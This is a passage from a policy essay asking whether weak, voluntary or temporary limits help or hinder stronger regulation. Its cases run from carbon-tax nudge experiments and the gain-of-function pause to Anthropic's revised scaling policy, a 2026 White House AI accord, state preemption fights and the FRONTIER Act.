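Unlike the evidence from Montreal, the evidence for the substitute hypothesis includes randomised experiments. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six. Some participants could choose only whether to adopt a carbon tax, while others could also adopt a nudge, which would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. The second group could choose both policies, but offering the nudge lowered support for the tax. The result held in an experiment with people who had been involved in policymaking.

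The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope that they could solve the problem without paying much. Their evidence is that the crowding out disappeared when they made the tax seem less costly and disclosed how little the nudge would achieve. People still supported the nudge as much as before.

Seth Werfel (2017) found a similar effect with real behaviour, in *Household Behaviour Crowds Out Support for Climate Change Policy When Sufficient Progress Is Perceived*. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, many Japanese households cut their electricity use. In survey experiments with more than 14,000 people, Werfel asked a randomly chosen group to report what they had done to save energy before giving their views on policy. This group was about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions than those who had not reported their actions. The effect was larger among people who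 had done more to save energy.

A 13% relative fall would lower the 30% chance in the example to about 26%. The weak limit worth 1 point would still be a good idea, because it would raise the average reduction from 3 points to about 3.3. The one worth 0.1 points would not, because it would lower the average to about 2.7.

That calculation goes further than the evidence supports, because survey answers are a poor guide to how a legislature would vote. Both studies measured opinions minutes after a prompt, so neither could show whether people lost interest for good. A 2019 meta-analysis of other experiments on environmental behaviour, by Alexander Maki and colleagues, found that getting people to take one green action had, on average, almost no effect on their support for green policies. Small steps can therefore crowd out larger ones, but they don't always. Crowding out seems most likely when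 people think the small step has mostly solved the problem.

### A pause on dangerous virus research

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to spread among mammals. Biologists call this gain-of-function research, and they do it to learn how a pandemic might start. Accidents at federal laboratories that summer, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax, had alarmed officials. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, said the pause affected 21 projects. His agency later let ten of them continue.

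The government used this partial limit to develop a permanent system. During the pause, it paid for a long study of risks and benefits, which an advisory board used to recommend what that system should be. Researchers who wanted their funding restored had a reason to help finish the rules. In December 2017, officials lifted the pause and began sending the riskiest proposals to a special committee before funding them.

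On paper, the first step led to a lasting one, but the permanent system was in some ways weaker than the pause because its reviewers could approve the same experiments. They saw only a handful of proposals in the first five years, the government did not publish the reviewers' names, and privately funded work was exempt. The pause also did not settle which experiments to forbid, and in May 2025 President Trump again suspended funding for the most dangerous ones until officials wrote a stricter policy.

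### Anthropic's changed pledge

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped this promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic gave several reasons for replacing its old promise. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the strictest safeguards would need help from governments or the rest of the industry, and the US government had turned against regulation. Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead, and separates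 what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

These reasons are serious, and the first is a form of the second-best problem, but they were just as foreseeable in 2023. Karnofsky compared early commitments to a rough first product in order to explain why companies would revise them. In this case, the revision loosened the part that would have been most burdensome to keep.

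Other parts of the policy did spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within a year, and in 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Publishing a safety framework went from a voluntary practice to a legal duty in about two years, while the promise to stop training got weaker. This fits both hypotheses, because competition weakens only the steps that slow a company down.

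Even easy steps can become less useful once they are law. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own policy. This suggests to him that a company will give the authorities one document and follow a different one internally. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

### The White House Accord

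On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no auditor and sets no common testing method.

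Trump called the accord "morally binding". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin compares it with the agreements he used to negotiate with foreign investors on the government's behalf. Those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable by law. The companies wrote that they "believe" each of them "should" act, and Martin says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove them false. His larger complaint is that the accord doesn't change the commercial reasons to race.

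Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* collects other criticisms. Luiza Jarovsky, who studies AI governance, notes that the accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall points out that it sets no consequence for a breach. The psychologist Gary Marcus points out that it does not mention pacing, which two of the signatories' companies had been calling for that same month.

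The accord may be partly enforceable. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says, in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), that the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The signatories end by writing that each company is "committed to doing this", which would help such a case. But the accord's main terms are undefined, so it would be difficult to show that a company had broken its promise.

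The same deal had a predecessor in the voluntary pledges President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that the White House knew pledges would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. The order came three months later and led to a federal institute for testing models. The first step did lead to a stronger one, but Trump was able to undo most of it by revoking the order when he returned to office. The institute survives under a new name, though Sanger calls it a bit player.

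Those who signed or defended the 2026 accord disagree about which hypothesis it fits. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's answer to that summer's safety failures, which is what the substitute hypothesis would predict. But the public does not seem to have been satisfied, since 66% of registered voters in an October survey wanted more regulation of AI. Without the same survey from just before the accord, nobody can rule out a drop of a few points, but demand for regulation plainly remained high.

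### A floor or a ceiling for the states

In the United States, a federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. States may still pass stricter rules if the federal law sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling. A ceiling would therefore legally block stronger limits at the state level, as the substitute hypothesis predicts.

The industry has wanted a federal ceiling on state AI rules for some time. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, and that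 a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The case for a single standard has some basis. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA, a technology trade association. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, as replying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The rapid gains from better algorithms support his point. Small businesses also don't train frontier models, so Schruers's argument has little force against rules that apply only to the largest training runs.

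Fiefia's own bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It failed in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as children's safety and fraud for the states. Amodei would let the states go further on most safety rules, and says that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness.

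A regulatory floor helps only if some state sets stronger rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the challenge to the 2024 law by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Congress after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July, is the bill closest to setting a federal standard. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents within 72 hours, including incidents with models they use only internally. These are duties to disclose. The bill's only direct limit on development is that the Secretary of Commerce could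 suspend the development or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal requirements a minimum that states could add to. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

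The elections explain the shift. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and will take control in January 2027. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democrats are divided over licences, liability and taxes, and predicts that many proposals will not pass before the 2028 elections.

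In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one of the stronger bills, which would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency is ready to protect the public. Like the gain-of-function pause, the restriction would stay in force until the permanent system exists. The bill has very little chance of surviving a veto.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, sees ways around the veto for smaller measures, such as attaching them to the annual defence bill or questioning company staff under oath, but he does not think these will be enough. He expects real limits to pass only after another shock at least as large as the attack on Hugging Face, and wants people to draft good laws now so they are ready. Fist and colleagues are more sceptical of pacing, but they also say the version they would prefer will be impossible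 to carry out unless the government prepares first.

### What helps a second step follow

The cases suggest that several features make a stronger limit more likely to follow a weak one, but there is no strong evidence that any of them would have this effect for AI.

| Feature | Where it comes from | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews on fixed dates, with power to tighten the limit without a new treaty or law | Montreal Protocol | Moderate. The parties used it twice in five years, but new science pushed them |
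| A plain statement of how little the step achieves | The carbon tax experiments | Good for opinions in surveys, untested on legislators |
| Something profitable for the limited companies to sell instead | DuPont and the CFC replacements | Moderate for ozone, weak for AI |
| A cost for staying outside | Montreal trade rules | Moderate, though payments to poorer countries also helped |
| A restriction that lasts until the permanent rule is ready | Gain-of-function pause | Weak. One case, and the permanent rule was narrow |
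| Somebody other than the limited company decides when it may stop complying | Anthropic's pledge, the 2023 and 2026 accords | Suggestive. Voluntary promises loosened, but there is no matching case with an outside judge |
| Freedom for other authorities to go further | State AI laws | Mostly logic. A ceiling blocks stricter state rules, but a floor does not produce them |

Fixed review dates look like the most worthwhile provision, because the parties give up little by agreeing to them at the start and a limit on training goes out of date so quickly. For example, better algorithms will let developers train ever more capable models just below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, without any of the bill's duties. An agency with the power to change the threshold could prevent this by lowering it, but a hostile administration could use the same power to raise it. Congress might therefore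 allow the agency to lower the threshold alone but require a vote to raise it.

It would be even easier for a company that announces a six-week delay to publish its own estimate of how long the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities. If Lifland's figure of two or three days is about right, few legislators who read the estimate would think the delay had made a law unnecessary. Companies have an obvious reason not to volunteer such a number, but embedded evaluators and journalists could ask for it.
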